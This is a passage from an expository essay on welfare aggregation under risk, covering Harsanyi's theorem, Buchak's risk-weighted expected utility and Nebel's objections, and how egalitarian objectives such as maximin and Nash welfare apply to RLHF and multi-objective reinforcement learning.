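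This route doesn't help those who value equality as a relation between people. Mongin and Pivato note that even if we leave the scale open, Harsanyi's premises imply a sum of separate terms, one for each person. Trade-offs between Ann and Bob therefore can't depend on how a third person, Carol, is doing. Suppose Ann and Bob can have well-being levels of (10, 4) or (7, 6). If Carol has 6, the second option makes all three nearly equal. If she has 10, a large gap remains under both options, and an egalitarian has less reason to accept the lower total. But with square-root utilities, (10, 4) scores 5.16 and (7, 6) scores 5.10, so society chooses (10, 4) in both cases.

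Changing the scale of well-being also can't make C better than B. Ann and Bob each face the same chances in both prospects on any scale, so ex ante Pareto still requires society to be indifferent between B and C.

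## Relaxing expected utility for individuals as well as society

Diamond exempted society from the independence axiom but kept it for individuals. Some philosophers and economists think individuals needn't obey it either. If Ann may reasonably care about how bad her worst outcomes are, not only her average outcome, society can do the same without needing an exemption. The argument that D (equal share) is no better than A (fixed inequality) then fails at its first step, because Ann and Bob no longer have to be indifferent between D and B (coin flip).

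### Risk-weighted expected utility

Suppose Ann can have a utility of 1 for certain, or a gamble that gives 5 with probability ¼, 0 with probability ¼ and 1 otherwise. She might take the certain 1. The two options have a ½ chance of 1 in common. If we change that shared 1 to 0, she chooses between a ½ chance of 1 and a ¼ chance of 5, with 0 otherwise in both cases. She might now prefer the chance of 5. These choices violate independence, because we changed only what the two options had in common. This pattern is known as the Allais paradox, and the numbers come from McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*.

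The philosopher Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, holds that such choices can be rational. She thinks that a person's utilities and probabilities don't settle how to value a gamble, because people can also differ in how much weight they give to their worse prospects. A *risk function* r describes this third attitude. List the possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, …, uₖ, and let qᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The *risk-weighted expected utility* of the gamble is

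u₁ + r(q₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(q₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(qₖ)(uₖ − uₖ₋₁).

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a person cares proportionately less about benefits that come only in the luckier cases.

In Buchak's example, someone could leave a dull job, worth 4, for a start-up that might turn out to be worth 1, 4, 6 or 7, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.01. The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01, just enough to justify leaving. The start-up guarantees 1, and it adds 3 more with probability 0.8, a further 2 with probability 0.3 and a further 1 with probability 0.01. The formula weights each of these gains by r(p) instead of p. With r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, so this person keeps the dull job.

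The same function produces Ann's choices. The certain 1 is worth more than the gamble (1 versus 0.81), and the ¼ chance of 5 is worth more than the ½ chance of 1 (0.31 versus 0.25).

Harsanyi objected to Sen that utility already includes a person's attitude to risk. On Buchak's theory, utility doesn't include all of that attitude. Ann can be cautious about utility itself, not just about money.

With r(p) = p², an even chance of 1 or 0 is worth 0.25. Ann and Bob therefore both prefer D to B, and strong ex ante Pareto requires society to prefer it too. (The ½ in D now means a utility halfway up Buchak's scale. It no longer stands for whatever they find as good as the coin flip.)

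Society's aversion to inequality still has to match people's aversion to risk. Ann and Bob both find (¼, ¼) as good as the flip, and anonymity and state dominance imply that the flip is as good as A, so society must find (¼, ¼) as good as A. D is better than (¼, ¼) for both people, so it is also better than A. This conclusion doesn't override any unanimous preference.

### From attitudes to risk to weights on people

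Buchak applies the same formula to distributions, replacing the probability of reaching a level of utility with the share of the population that reaches it. For two people and r(p) = p², the value of a distribution is ¾ of the lower utility plus ¼ of the higher, so (10, 10) is worth 10 and (14, 6) is worth 8. In a larger group, the weights are proportional to 1, 3, 5 and so on from the best-off person down. The two extremes are the plain average, where r(p) = p gives everyone the same weight, and maximin, where r(p) is 0 until p reaches 1 and all the weight goes to the worst-off.

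With rank weights, unlike Harsanyi's sum, the best trade-off between two people can depend on how well off others are. McCarthy and colleagues turn the Allais gambles into distributions among four people. With r(p) = p², (1, 1, 1, 1) is better than (5, 0, 1, 1), but (5, 0, 0, 0) is better than (1, 1, 0, 0). In each comparison, the last two people are unaffected. An egalitarian can say that moving from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (5, 0, 1, 1) destroys perfect equality, whereas in the second comparison both distributions are quite unequal, so the one with the larger total is better.

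Buchak explains why attitudes to risk should determine how much weight people get by imagining, as Harsanyi did, someone who has an equal chance of being anyone in society. Unlike Harsanyi, she has to say which risk function this person uses, since reasonable people differ in their attitudes to risk.

Buchak's answer draws on how we choose for strangers. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You might reasonably choose heat for yourself. But if you don't know how your acquaintance feels about risk, she thinks you should choose ice. She concludes that we should choose for others as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless we know otherwise. If everyone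 behind the veil of ignorance has this attitude, they will agree on a rule that favours the worse off.

Buchak calls the result *relative prioritarianism*. Anyone who would have done better under another policy is owed a justification. The view gives priority to people who are worse off than others because Buchak thinks they are owed a stronger justification, not because inequality is bad in itself.

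Buchak also uses the theory to explain a finding by the health economist Erik Nord. Participants in his study counted the interests of the worst-off about five times as much as those of the best-off, but most were not nearly so cautious about risks to themselves. On her account, this is because society uses the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, and most people are less cautious than that.

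But relaxing expected utility avoids the conflict here only if people are as cautious about their own risks as society is about inequality. If Ann and Bob are both neutral about risk, with r(p) = p, while society uses p², the conflict returns. Society then chooses 0.4 each over B by state dominance, although Ann and Bob both prefer B.

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to an earlier step in the derivation. Weithman argues that Buchak isn't entitled to assume an equal chance of being anyone, an assumption Rawls also rejected, and that another hypothesis in her defence is untenable. Weithman concludes that the rank-weighted rule fails for one of Buchak's most important cases, the question of distribution that Rawls posed.

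### Nebel's cases

Buchak's argument covers only distributions that are certain. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, asks what it implies for policies with uncertain outcomes. He assumes that society and every individual have the same risk function, which avoids the difficulty about differing attitudes. His examples use the weights given by r(p) = p².

Someone behind the veil doesn't know how a coin will land or who they are. Nebel argues they should treat these two kinds of ignorance alike. With two people and one coin, there are four equally likely possibilities, and the risk function applies once to all four. The table adapts his cases to Ann and Bob.

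| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Rank-weighted value on heads, tails | Value to Ann, Bob | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | (52, 24) | (24, 52) | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 |
| K | (32, 32) | (56, 24) | 32, 32 | 38, 26 | 30 |
| L | (24, 32) | (56, 32) | 26, 38 | 32, 32 | 30 |
| M | (32, 28) | (60, 32) | 29, 39 | 39, 29 | 32 |

Behind the veil, K guarantees 24, with a ¾ chance of 8 more and a ¼ chance of another 24 on top of that. Its value is 24 + 4.5 + 1.5 = 30. J is worth 31, so the rule ranks J above K, even though the same rank weights make K's distribution better than J's however the coin lands. The rule also ranks J above L, but Ann and Bob both prefer L to J.

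So this rule violates both state dominance and ex ante Pareto, while egalitarians usually give up one to keep the other. It violates both because the veil hides too much. K and L differ in who gets what and when, but they look identical from behind the veil because each contains the numbers 56, 32, 32 and 24.

Society could handle the two kinds of ignorance separately, by first working out the rank-weighted value of each outcome and then applying the risk function to the coin. K would then score 32 and M 31.5, so society would choose K, although Ann and Bob both prefer M. It would be avoiding a risk to its total score that no individual bears. Nebel points out that Ann and Bob's preference for M doesn't depend on Buchak's theory, because M gives each of them at least as good a chance as K of reaching any given level.

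Suppose instead that society works out what each prospect is worth to each person and then applies the rank weights. L now scores 32 and M scores 31.5. But M gives the better distribution whether the coin lands heads (29 to 26) or tails (39 to 38). Nebel imagines that the result of the toss is written under a napkin. A society using this rule should refuse to look, even for free, because it knows that either result would make it choose M.

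These failures don't come from an unlucky choice of rule. Nebel proves that anonymity, state dominance and ex ante Pareto conflict whenever individuals violate independence in the way Ann did. Her earlier choices are enough to show this. Toss a coin twice, and compare two plans:

| Plan | Heads, then heads | Heads, then tails | Tails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob gambles | (1, 5) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
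| Ann gambles | (5, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

If Bob gambles, Ann gets 1 for certain, which she prefers to the mixture of 5, 0 and 1 she would otherwise face. Bob gets a ¼ chance of 5, which he prefers to the ½ chance of 1 he would otherwise have. They have the same attitude to risk, and both want Bob to gamble. But in every column the two plans give the same pair of utilities, sometimes with Ann's and Bob's swapped. Anonymity and state dominance therefore imply that the plans are equally good, while ex ante Pareto requires society to prefer the one in which Bob gambles.

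Nebel thinks this undermines Buchak's argument from her theory of individual choice to the rank-weighted rule, but doesn't refute either the theory or the rule. Buchak says a policy must be justifiable to each person, and it is hard to see how society could justify J to Ann and Bob when L was available. An egalitarian who defends rank weights without appealing to the veil faces only the milder choice between state dominance and ex ante Pareto.

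### A social ranking without the expected utility axioms

McCarthy and colleagues approach the problem from the other side. They ask how much of Harsanyi's conclusion survives if we assume nothing about risk beyond a ranking of prospects for individuals. This *individual ranking* is the same for everyone, and it says when one prospect is at least as good for Ann as another is for Bob. It must be transitive but need not satisfy completeness, continuity or independence. They impose three conditions on the social ranking:

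- *Anteriority*: if each person has the same probability of ending up at each level of well-being under two prospects, the prospects are equally good.
- *Reduction to Prospects*: if everyone is certain to share the same fate, society ranks prospects as the individual ranking does.
- *Two-Stage Anonymity*: if a lottery leads to one of two prospects, swapping people's places within one of them makes the lottery neither better nor worse.

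Exactly one social ranking satisfies these conditions for any given individual ranking. It orders prospects according to which would be better for someone with an equal chance of being each person.

In the two-person proof, any prospect, such as A, is the same as a coin flip between A and A. By Two-Stage Anonymity, we can swap Ann and Bob on tails, which turns A into B. Each person now has an even chance of 1 or 0. They have the same chances in C, so B is as good as C by Anteriority. And since Ann and Bob always share a fate in C, by Reduction to Prospects, society should value C as an individual would value an even chance of 1 or 0.

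An equal chance of being anyone is thus a conclusion of the argument rather than an assumption, so Weithman's objection to assuming it doesn't by itself count against the rule.

A, B and C are equally good whatever people think about risk. Two-Stage Anonymity removes any value in the fair chance that B gives Bob, and Anteriority removes any value in the equal results that C guarantees. Only D's rank depends on the individual ranking. Under expected utility, D is as good as the others. With r(p) = p², D is better, with a value of 0.5 compared with 0.25 for the others. If people like risk, for example with r(p) = √p, D is worse than A, with a value of 0.5 compared with 0.71.

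McCarthy and colleagues call these social rankings "quasi utilitarian" because they are indifferent to both kinds of equality under risk. But when outcomes involve no risk, the rankings can look as egalitarian as one likes. For a fixed population, the three conditions are compatible with any ranking of riskless outcomes that satisfies anonymity, including maximin.

So an egalitarian can use this route to justify preferring (10, 10) to (14, 6) and letting the comparison depend on how other people fare. It cannot justify Diamond's preference for B over A or the ex post egalitarian's preference for C over B. D ranks above C, but that reflects caution about a shared risk, since Ann and Bob are as well off as each other in both.

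The judgments about outcomes that are certain also depend on people being cautious in the right way. McCarthy and colleagues note that the risk functions with the best empirical support are S-shaped. In a large population, these functions can imply that it is better to take from people who are fairly well off and give to people who are even better off. An egalitarian who wants to avoid this must appeal, as Buchak does, to the attitudes to risk that people ought to have rather than those they actually have.

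Diamond's defenders can't avoid the theorem's conclusion just by rejecting independence for society, because none of the theorem's conditions requires it. Two-Stage Anonymity follows from a weaker principle, that two prospects are equally good if they give the same probability to every pattern of well-being, regardless of who has which level. A and B do this, so anyone who prefers B must hold that it matters whether the same person would be worse off each time. Prioritarians instead reject Reduction to Prospects if they are more cautious on Ann's behalf than is good for her by the individual ranking.

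The resulting rule is the one Nebel criticises, which ranks J above both K and L when r(p) = p². McCarthy and colleagues prove more generally that if the three conditions hold for groups of every size, the social ranking satisfies ex ante Pareto only if the individual ranking satisfies essentially the corresponding form of independence. The rule also violates dominance. For example, (−1, 3) and (−2, 6) are each as good as (0, 0) when r(p) = p², but a coin flip between them is worth −¼, so society would rather give each person −⅛ for certain, even though that is worse than either outcome of the flip. If the individual ranking is complete and suitably continuous, the social ranking can respect dominance in general only if individuals maximise expected utility, in which case society maximises the expected sum of their utilities.

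Someone who rejects independence for individuals but wants to keep ex ante Pareto must therefore give up Two-Stage Anonymity. McCarthy and colleagues suggest looking for a weaker condition that would still treat people impartially and give no value to fair chances, but leave that search to future work.

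## Egalitarian objectives for AI systems that serve many people

A society can leave the conflict between equality, individualism and rationality unresolved for a long time. This is harder for people who train an AI system, because most training methods need a single objective, and the system may then serve millions of people who want different things.

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will choose, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training one reward model on everyone's comparisons combines their preferences in a particular way, even if the developers didn't intend to choose one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as an implicit aggregation rule.

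*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rule is equivalent to the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. The Borda count ignores how much people care. If two users slightly prefer a formal answer to a friendly one and a third can't follow the formal answer at all, the formal answer wins by two votes to one, even though the friendly answer could have the higher total utility.

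### Harsanyi's theorem as a design argument

If pooling is arbitrary, some AI researchers would replace it with an objective based on Harsanyi's theorem. A system that takes the place of society must then maximise a weighted sum of its users' utilities, provided Harsanyi's premises hold. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace this argument to work by Critch and Russell in 2017 and by Demski in 2018.

For an AI system, the premise that society is rational becomes a design choice, because designers can decide whether the machine satisfies the postulates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to, since expected utility theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency, and that one could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only within a particular task. An egalitarian could therefore follow Diamond and have the system value fair chances. The machine would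 then have the problems we found for society, and might choose a coin flip even though either result would be worse than not flipping.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that even someone who accepts Harsanyi's sum as an ideal shouldn't simply add up the preferences collected for training. Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to preferences about one's own welfare, but annotators often judge something else, such as whether an answer is harmful. If most of them fail to recognise an antisemitic trope, averaging their judgments builds the mistake into the system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss remedies such as choosing annotators who are most affected by the harm and, where disagreement is serious, giving all the weight to the person who objects most strongly.

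A utilitarian could accept some of these egalitarian-looking remedies, since the people most affected by a harm tend to know the most about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves warn that a rule for combining data should not be confused with the social objective it serves.

They also object to building one system to maximise humanity's combined preferences, because it would need comparisons of utility that people are unlikely to agree on, the computation would be intractable, and no developer has an incentive to build it. They prefer many systems, each following standards negotiated by the people it affects. This changes who sets the objective but doesn't remove our problem. If Ann and Bob negotiate a standard for a system that allocates something scarce, they still have to decide whether a coin flip is as good as an equal share.

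*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) explains how Harsanyi's theorem fits with another family of theorems that machine learning papers sometimes cite. These allow society to add up a nonlinear function of each person's value, such as a power of it. Pitis points out that they are consistent with Harsanyi's theorem because the function can be nonlinear only if the values for individuals and society aren't all vNM utilities. Sen's Sunday speaker relied on the same point when he added up a concave function of welfare levels that weren't vNM utilities.

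That way out is often closed in reinforcement learning. The standard framework assumes that a person prefers whichever policy has the higher expected total reward, which makes the person's total reward a vNM utility by definition. A designer who takes the logarithms of these totals before adding them must therefore violate either ex ante Pareto or one of the rationality postulates. (Pitis's own theorem concerns people who discount the future at different rates, which causes trouble even for a plain sum.)

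### Welfare functions in training

Researchers have nevertheless been training systems on egalitarian objectives for several years. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) mentions two early examples. In 2022 Bakker and colleagues used isoelastic welfare functions to fine-tune language models towards consensus among people who disagreed. In 2024 Chakraborty and colleagues published MaxMin-RLHF, which learns several reward models from human feedback and applies maximin to them. Researchers have also applied maximin to systems with several goals, as in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

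Zhong and colleagues record which group made each comparison, estimate a separate reward function for each group, and then choose one policy for everyone. The policy can maximise the average of the groups' expected utilities, the lowest of them, or their geometric mean. Economists call the geometric mean *Nash welfare*, and it ranks outcomes in the same order as the product of the utilities.

In their main example, half the users assign utility 1 to a short answer, ½ to a medium one and 0 to a long one. The other half have the opposite preferences. If we pool the comparisons, each answer beats each of the others exactly half the time, so a single reward model can't identify the medium answer as the compromise. With a separate reward function for each group, the short answer gives the two groups utilities of (1, 0), the long one (0, 1) and the medium one (½, ½). Both maximin and Nash welfare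 choose the medium answer, while the average ranks all three equally.

Zhong and colleagues consider only policies that always give the same answer to the same question. This restriction matters because a system that chose at random between the short and long answers would also give each group an expected utility of ½, so both welfare functions would rank it as high as one that always gives the medium answer. The same is true of a system that gives short answers to half the questions people ask and long answers to the rest.

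Like the rest of the isoelastic family, Nash welfare requires a meaningful zero point for utility. Users' comparisons between answers don't provide one, because adding a constant to all their utilities would leave those comparisons unchanged. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of constant can change which policy ranks highest, and they state their guarantees for one fixed choice.

A welfare function can also guide earlier stages of training. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses an isoelastic welfare function to decide whose preferences to ask about when human labels are expensive and an AI simulator supplies the rest. In this paper, "utility" means how accurately the labels represent a person's preferences, not how well the person's life goes.

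In their tests on simulated users, human labels covered 20% of the comparisons. With equal weights and no inequality aversion, their method gave the worst-represented 10% of users in one collection an accuracy score of 87.5%, compared with 81.8% when they chose the comparisons at random. Strong inequality aversion, equivalent to ρ = 6 in our isoelastic formula, added only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points for the worst-represented 10% across the four main collections. Doubling the weight on a chosen group without inequality aversion raised that group's score much more, by 9 to 10 points.

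Most of these differences disappeared once Ding and colleagues trained a model on the labels. In the two collections where they compared four welfare settings, changing the setting moved each measure of how well the model predicted the original users' preferences by at most 0.13 points. How they selected comparisons under a given setting had a larger effect. So an egalitarian objective at one stage of training doesn't guarantee a noticeably more equal system at the end.

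Another approach is to give different users different policies. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that assistants with user accounts already have some information about each user. If half the users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, and the other half get the reverse, no single lottery over the answers can raise average utility above ½. A system that distinguishes the two groups can give every user a utility of 1.

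Brodkey and colleagues train one policy that responds to group membership, and they guarantee a level of welfare to every group at once, even when the groups overlap. They measure the shortfall by *distortion*, the average utility a group would get from its own best single lottery divided by the average utility it actually gets. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a mean distortion of 1.08. Under a method that gave everyone the same lottery, the figure was 1.28, so the worst-served group got about 78% of the utility its own best lottery would have given it.

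Personalisation avoids the conflict between Ann and Bob by making (1, 1) possible. It works for coffee and for answers to private questions, but not when a system has one hospital bed to allocate or when one moderation rule has to apply to a whole forum. The guarantee also concerns averages, so a group counts as having ½ if half of its members get 1 and the other half get 0.

Such methods are still uncommon. Rosenfeld and Xu write in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2026) that most research on aligning language models maximises a single reward and hasn't made welfare a core design principle. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) finds that standard training systematically serves minority preference groups less well, though its evidence comes from controlled preference data. Some methods that mention social welfare don't address fairness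 between users. *GTAlign* (2025), for instance, maximises the geometric mean of one user's welfare and a welfare score for the model.

### Where the expectation goes

All of these objectives leave open the question we asked about concave aggregation: whether to average each person's utility and then compute social welfare, or compute social welfare for each outcome and then average it. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have their own names for the two methods. In their setting, a system follows a policy through a series of steps and collects a separate reward for each objective, or for each person. A person's total reward over one run is their *return*.

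- *Scalarised expected returns* is averaging utilities: the welfare function applies to each person's expected return.
- *Expected scalarised returns* is averaging social welfare: the welfare function applies to the returns of each run.

Here are the scores for A (fixed inequality), B (coin flip), C (shared fate) and D (equal share). The first row uses scalarised expected returns, and the other rows use expected scalarised returns.

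| Objective | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of expected utilities | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected product | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Expected geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B scores as high as D under the minimum of expected utilities, where a fair chance counts as equality. B's expected minimum is 0, because one person ends up with 0 whichever way the coin lands.

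The expected product ranks C, an even chance of 1 each or 0 each, above D, which is ½ each for certain. The expected geometric mean ranks them equally, as does Fleurbaey's expected equally distributed equivalent. The product and the geometric mean rank certain outcomes in the same way, but they differ under risk because doubling Ann's and Bob's utilities doubles the geometric mean and quadruples the product. When both have ½, the product is only ¼, so the expected product is ¼ for D and ½ for C. The geometric mean of two equal utilities is that utility, so the expected geometric mean is ½ for both.

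Summing the logarithms gives a third answer. This sum also ranks risk-free outcomes in the same order as the product, but the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so any chance of leaving someone with 0 makes a prospect infinitely bad. D then ranks above C. A developer who says only that a system "maximises Nash welfare" hasn't specified how it should treat risks that everyone shares.

The methods of Zhong, Brodkey, Ding and their colleagues all work with expected or average utilities. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead calculates welfare within each run and then takes the expectation, to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every run. Its example compares a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a policy that gives each person slightly less than ½ for certain. The geometric mean of the expected utilities is higher for the flip, while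 the expected geometric mean is higher for the certain policy. Both people have higher expected utility under the flip, so choosing the certain policy violates ex ante Pareto.

### What each choice requires of a policy

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the best policy depends on whether one averages social welfare or individual utilities. A system chooses between three actions using Nash welfare, which here is the product of Ann's and Bob's returns. Returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) reproduce the scores the paper reports. The products are 9, 16 and 9, so averaging social welfare favours the middle action. Averaging each person's utility first favours an even chance of the first or third action, because each person then has an expected return of 5, and 5 × 5 is 25.

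The coin flip does better here than any fixed choice of action. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about concave welfare functions in general. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, at least one optimal policy does not randomise.

A system that randomises can then have the same reason to flip the coin again as a society that prefers B to A. Whichever action the coin selects, carrying it out scores 9 and flipping again scores 25. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this difficulty for policies that discount future rewards. There may be an incentive to switch policies, depending on which state the system reaches. The difficulty disappears if the objective uses the long-run average reward per step, because the best achievable average is the same from every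 state.

Designers can prevent the reversal by committing to a policy in advance and having the system carry it out, as Machina's mother does. This is harder if the system replans at every step, or if its developers retrain it while people are still waiting their turn.

A system that maximises average social welfare has to remember what each person has received, because this can change the best action even if nothing else about the situation has changed. Suppose Ann already has 2 units when the system faces the same three actions. The totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27, so the best action is now the one that favours Bob. Averaging utilities needs less memory. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for a family of rank-weighted objectives applied to expected returns, some best policy depends only on the current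 state, provided it may randomise.

Remembering past returns is a technical burden. A more basic objection is that the system will sometimes override all its users, as when it chooses 0.4 each over B. If a competitor offered a system that flipped the coin, Ann and Bob would both have a reason to switch.

Kim and colleagues propose a framework that includes both methods and mixtures of them. The system transforms each run's returns, takes expectations, then combines these with a second function. The framework gives designers more options but doesn't resolve the conflict. For example, suppose the system takes the expected square root of each person's utility and multiplies the two results. A scores 0, B scores ¼ and D scores ½. The system then prefers B to A, which violates independence given anonymity, and prefers D to B, although Ann and Bob are both indifferent between those two.

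Learning to optimize such objectives now takes less data. When a welfare function is nonlinear, applying it to a noisy estimate of someone's expected return gives a biased result, and earlier methods needed much more data to compensate. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that removes this disadvantage for concave functions of expected returns. The data needed to come within ε of the best score grows in proportion to 1/ε², as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so halving the error takes about four times as much data.

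### Why one reward function can't express maximin

If a reward function could express an egalitarian objective, ordinary training methods could maximise it. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this is usually impossible for *Markovian* reward functions, where the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action. If such a function ranks all policies the same way as an objective based on several people's expected returns, then a fixed weighted sum of those people's rewards also gives that ranking. Maximin therefore can't be written as a single Markovian reward unless the same person is worst off, or tied for worst off, under every possible policy, in which case maximin just maximises that person's return.

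Suppose a system can give a good to Ann, give it to Bob, or flip a fair coin to decide who gets it. The minimum of their expected utilities is 0 if the system simply picks one of them and ½ if it flips the coin, so maximizing the minimum favors the coin flip. But if a reward function assigns x to giving Ann the good and y to giving it to Bob, the coin flip has an expected reward of (x + y)/2. No values of x and y make this higher than both x and y, so the reward function can't rank the coin flip above both other options.

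Skalse and Abate describe their result as analogous to Harsanyi's theorem, with complete runs of the system as outcomes and returns as utilities. Both of his premises have counterparts. Their objectives depend only on expected returns, so an objective must rank two policies equally if everyone is indifferent between them. A ranking of policies by the expected total of one reward also obeys expected utility theory. However, their proof has to work with infinitely many possible runs, and with only those probability distributions over runs that some policy can produce. They note that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't hold in general under such restrictions.

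The result requires the reward to rank *all* policies correctly. If we only want one policy to come out best, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some Markovian reward will achieve that. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly.

Their proof concerns the minimum of *expected* returns. We can write the expected minimum as a single reward if the system includes a running total for each person in its current state. Kim and colleagues use a method of this kind, setting each step's reward to the change in the welfare function. Suppose Ann and Bob both start at 0. Giving Ann one unit leaves the minimum at 0, so the reward is 0. Giving Bob one unit next raises the minimum to 1, so the reward is 1. Over a whole run, the rewards add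 up to the final minimum.

A reward function cannot represent the minimum of expected returns, however much memory it has. Even if the reward depended on everything that had happened, the value of a coin flip would still be the average of the values of its two results. An egalitarian who wants the system to value fair chances has to use a training method whose objective depends on the whole distribution of runs.

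### Fixed weights and changing weights

One paper appears to get around these results by calling maximin a weighted sum. In *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus*, Adachi, Chau and colleagues (2025) develop a method for group decisions, such as where to hold a conference, when influential members may sway public votes. They cite Harsanyi as showing that a positive linear combination of utilities is the only acceptable rule, and they count both the average and the minimum as such combinations because their definition lets the weights depend on the utilities.

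Harsanyi's theorem doesn't allow this. The minimum gives all the weight to Bob at (1, 0) and all of it to Ann at (0, 1), but the theorem requires one set of weights for every prospect. Suppose fixed weights a and b reproduced the minimum. The outcome (1, 0) has a minimum of 0, so a must be 0, and (0, 1) likewise makes b equal to 0. The weighted sum of (½, ½) would then be 0, although its minimum is ½. (Adding a constant doesn't help, because the minimum of (0, 0) is 0.)

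If weights could change with the utilities, the theorem would rule out almost nothing. For example, the product of the utilities 14 and 6 is 84, and giving each person a weight of 84/20 = 4.2 makes their weighted sum 84 too. We can find such weights for any welfare function as long as the utilities are positive.

The mistake is understandable, because a smooth concave objective behaves like a weighted sum for small changes around any one outcome. But the weights differ between outcomes, so the approximation can fail for a coin flip between two distant ones. Adachi and colleagues can still use their method with the minimum or with rank weights, since it doesn't depend on Harsanyi's theorem, but they can't cite the theorem to support that choice.

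### Repeated decisions

The choice between the two scalarisations can matter less when an AI system makes the same kind of decision thousands of times. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) say in *It's a matter of timescale* that scalarised expected returns suit a policy that runs many times when only its average performance matters, for example when a company processes large numbers of videos every day. Expected scalarised returns suit cases where one run matters by itself, such as when a patient will undergo a treatment only once. The paper adds a third option, which applies the welfare function at every step and adds up the results.

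We saw earlier that a hundred tosses of B leave Ann and Bob much closer to equality than one toss does, if each person's utility adds up across tosses. The table shows how quickly their shares of the total approach equality when the tosses are independent and each gives the winner one unit. It gives the standard deviation of one person's share, which averages 50%, and the average share of whoever ends up with less.

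| Number of flips | Standard deviation of each share | Average share of the person with less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percentage points | 0% |
| 10 | 16 points | 38% |
| 100 | 5 points | 46% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 49.6% |

After 100 flips, the number of units Ann wins has a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5, or 5 percentage points of the total. The minimum of expected shares is 50% in every row, and the last column gives the expected minimum. The two scalarisations therefore differ by 50 percentage points for one flip but by only 4 for a hundred. A system that judges each flip separately doesn't account for how the gap shrinks over many flips.

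A system that remembers past allocations can do better than one that allocates at random. If it gives the good to whoever has received less so far, each person has exactly 50 units after 100 decisions. It has to choose between a fair procedure and an equal result only on the first decision of each pair.

Repetition evens out luck between people only if the luck varies from one decision to the next. If a system understands Ann's dialect better than Bob's, Bob loses out in every conversation, and his disadvantage doesn't average out over a thousand conversations. Some losses also don't simply add up over time. Mertens and colleagues give the example of toxic substances, which can harm workers through one large dose, through the total over a month or through years of exposure. In their simulated work schedules, the three criteria lead to different policies, and they argue that a responsible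 employer would have to consider all three at once.

The same people must also be present for the whole series. Suppose a system flips one coin for each of a million different pairs of users. If we split each pair between two groups, the groups' average utilities will almost certainly differ by less than a percentage point, and a method that compares groups will not detect a problem. Yet half of the two million users will have received nothing. Each of them faced only one flip, so the difference between a fair chance and an equal result is as large for them as it was for Ann and Bob.

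## Different beliefs, different discount rates and unknown utilities

So far we have assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities, that everyone discounts the future in the same way, and that the system knows everyone's utilities. A system that acts for many people, its *principals*, can't rely on any of these assumptions. Ann may think a drought is likely while Bob doesn't. Ann may care mostly about this week and Bob about the next decade. The developers may have seen each of them make only one choice between two answers. Of the three assumptions, Harsanyi's theorem needs only the first. But a system that keeps the theorem's fixed weights may change its plans from day to day if people discount the future differently, and it can't calculate the weighted sum if it doesn't know their utilities. In each case we have to ask again whether a weighted sum does better than an egalitarian objective.

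### When principals disagree about the odds

When no coin or roulette wheel fixes the probabilities, economists use the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. It uses a person's choices to derive their utility function and the *subjective probability* they assign to each state of the world, so different people can have different probabilities.

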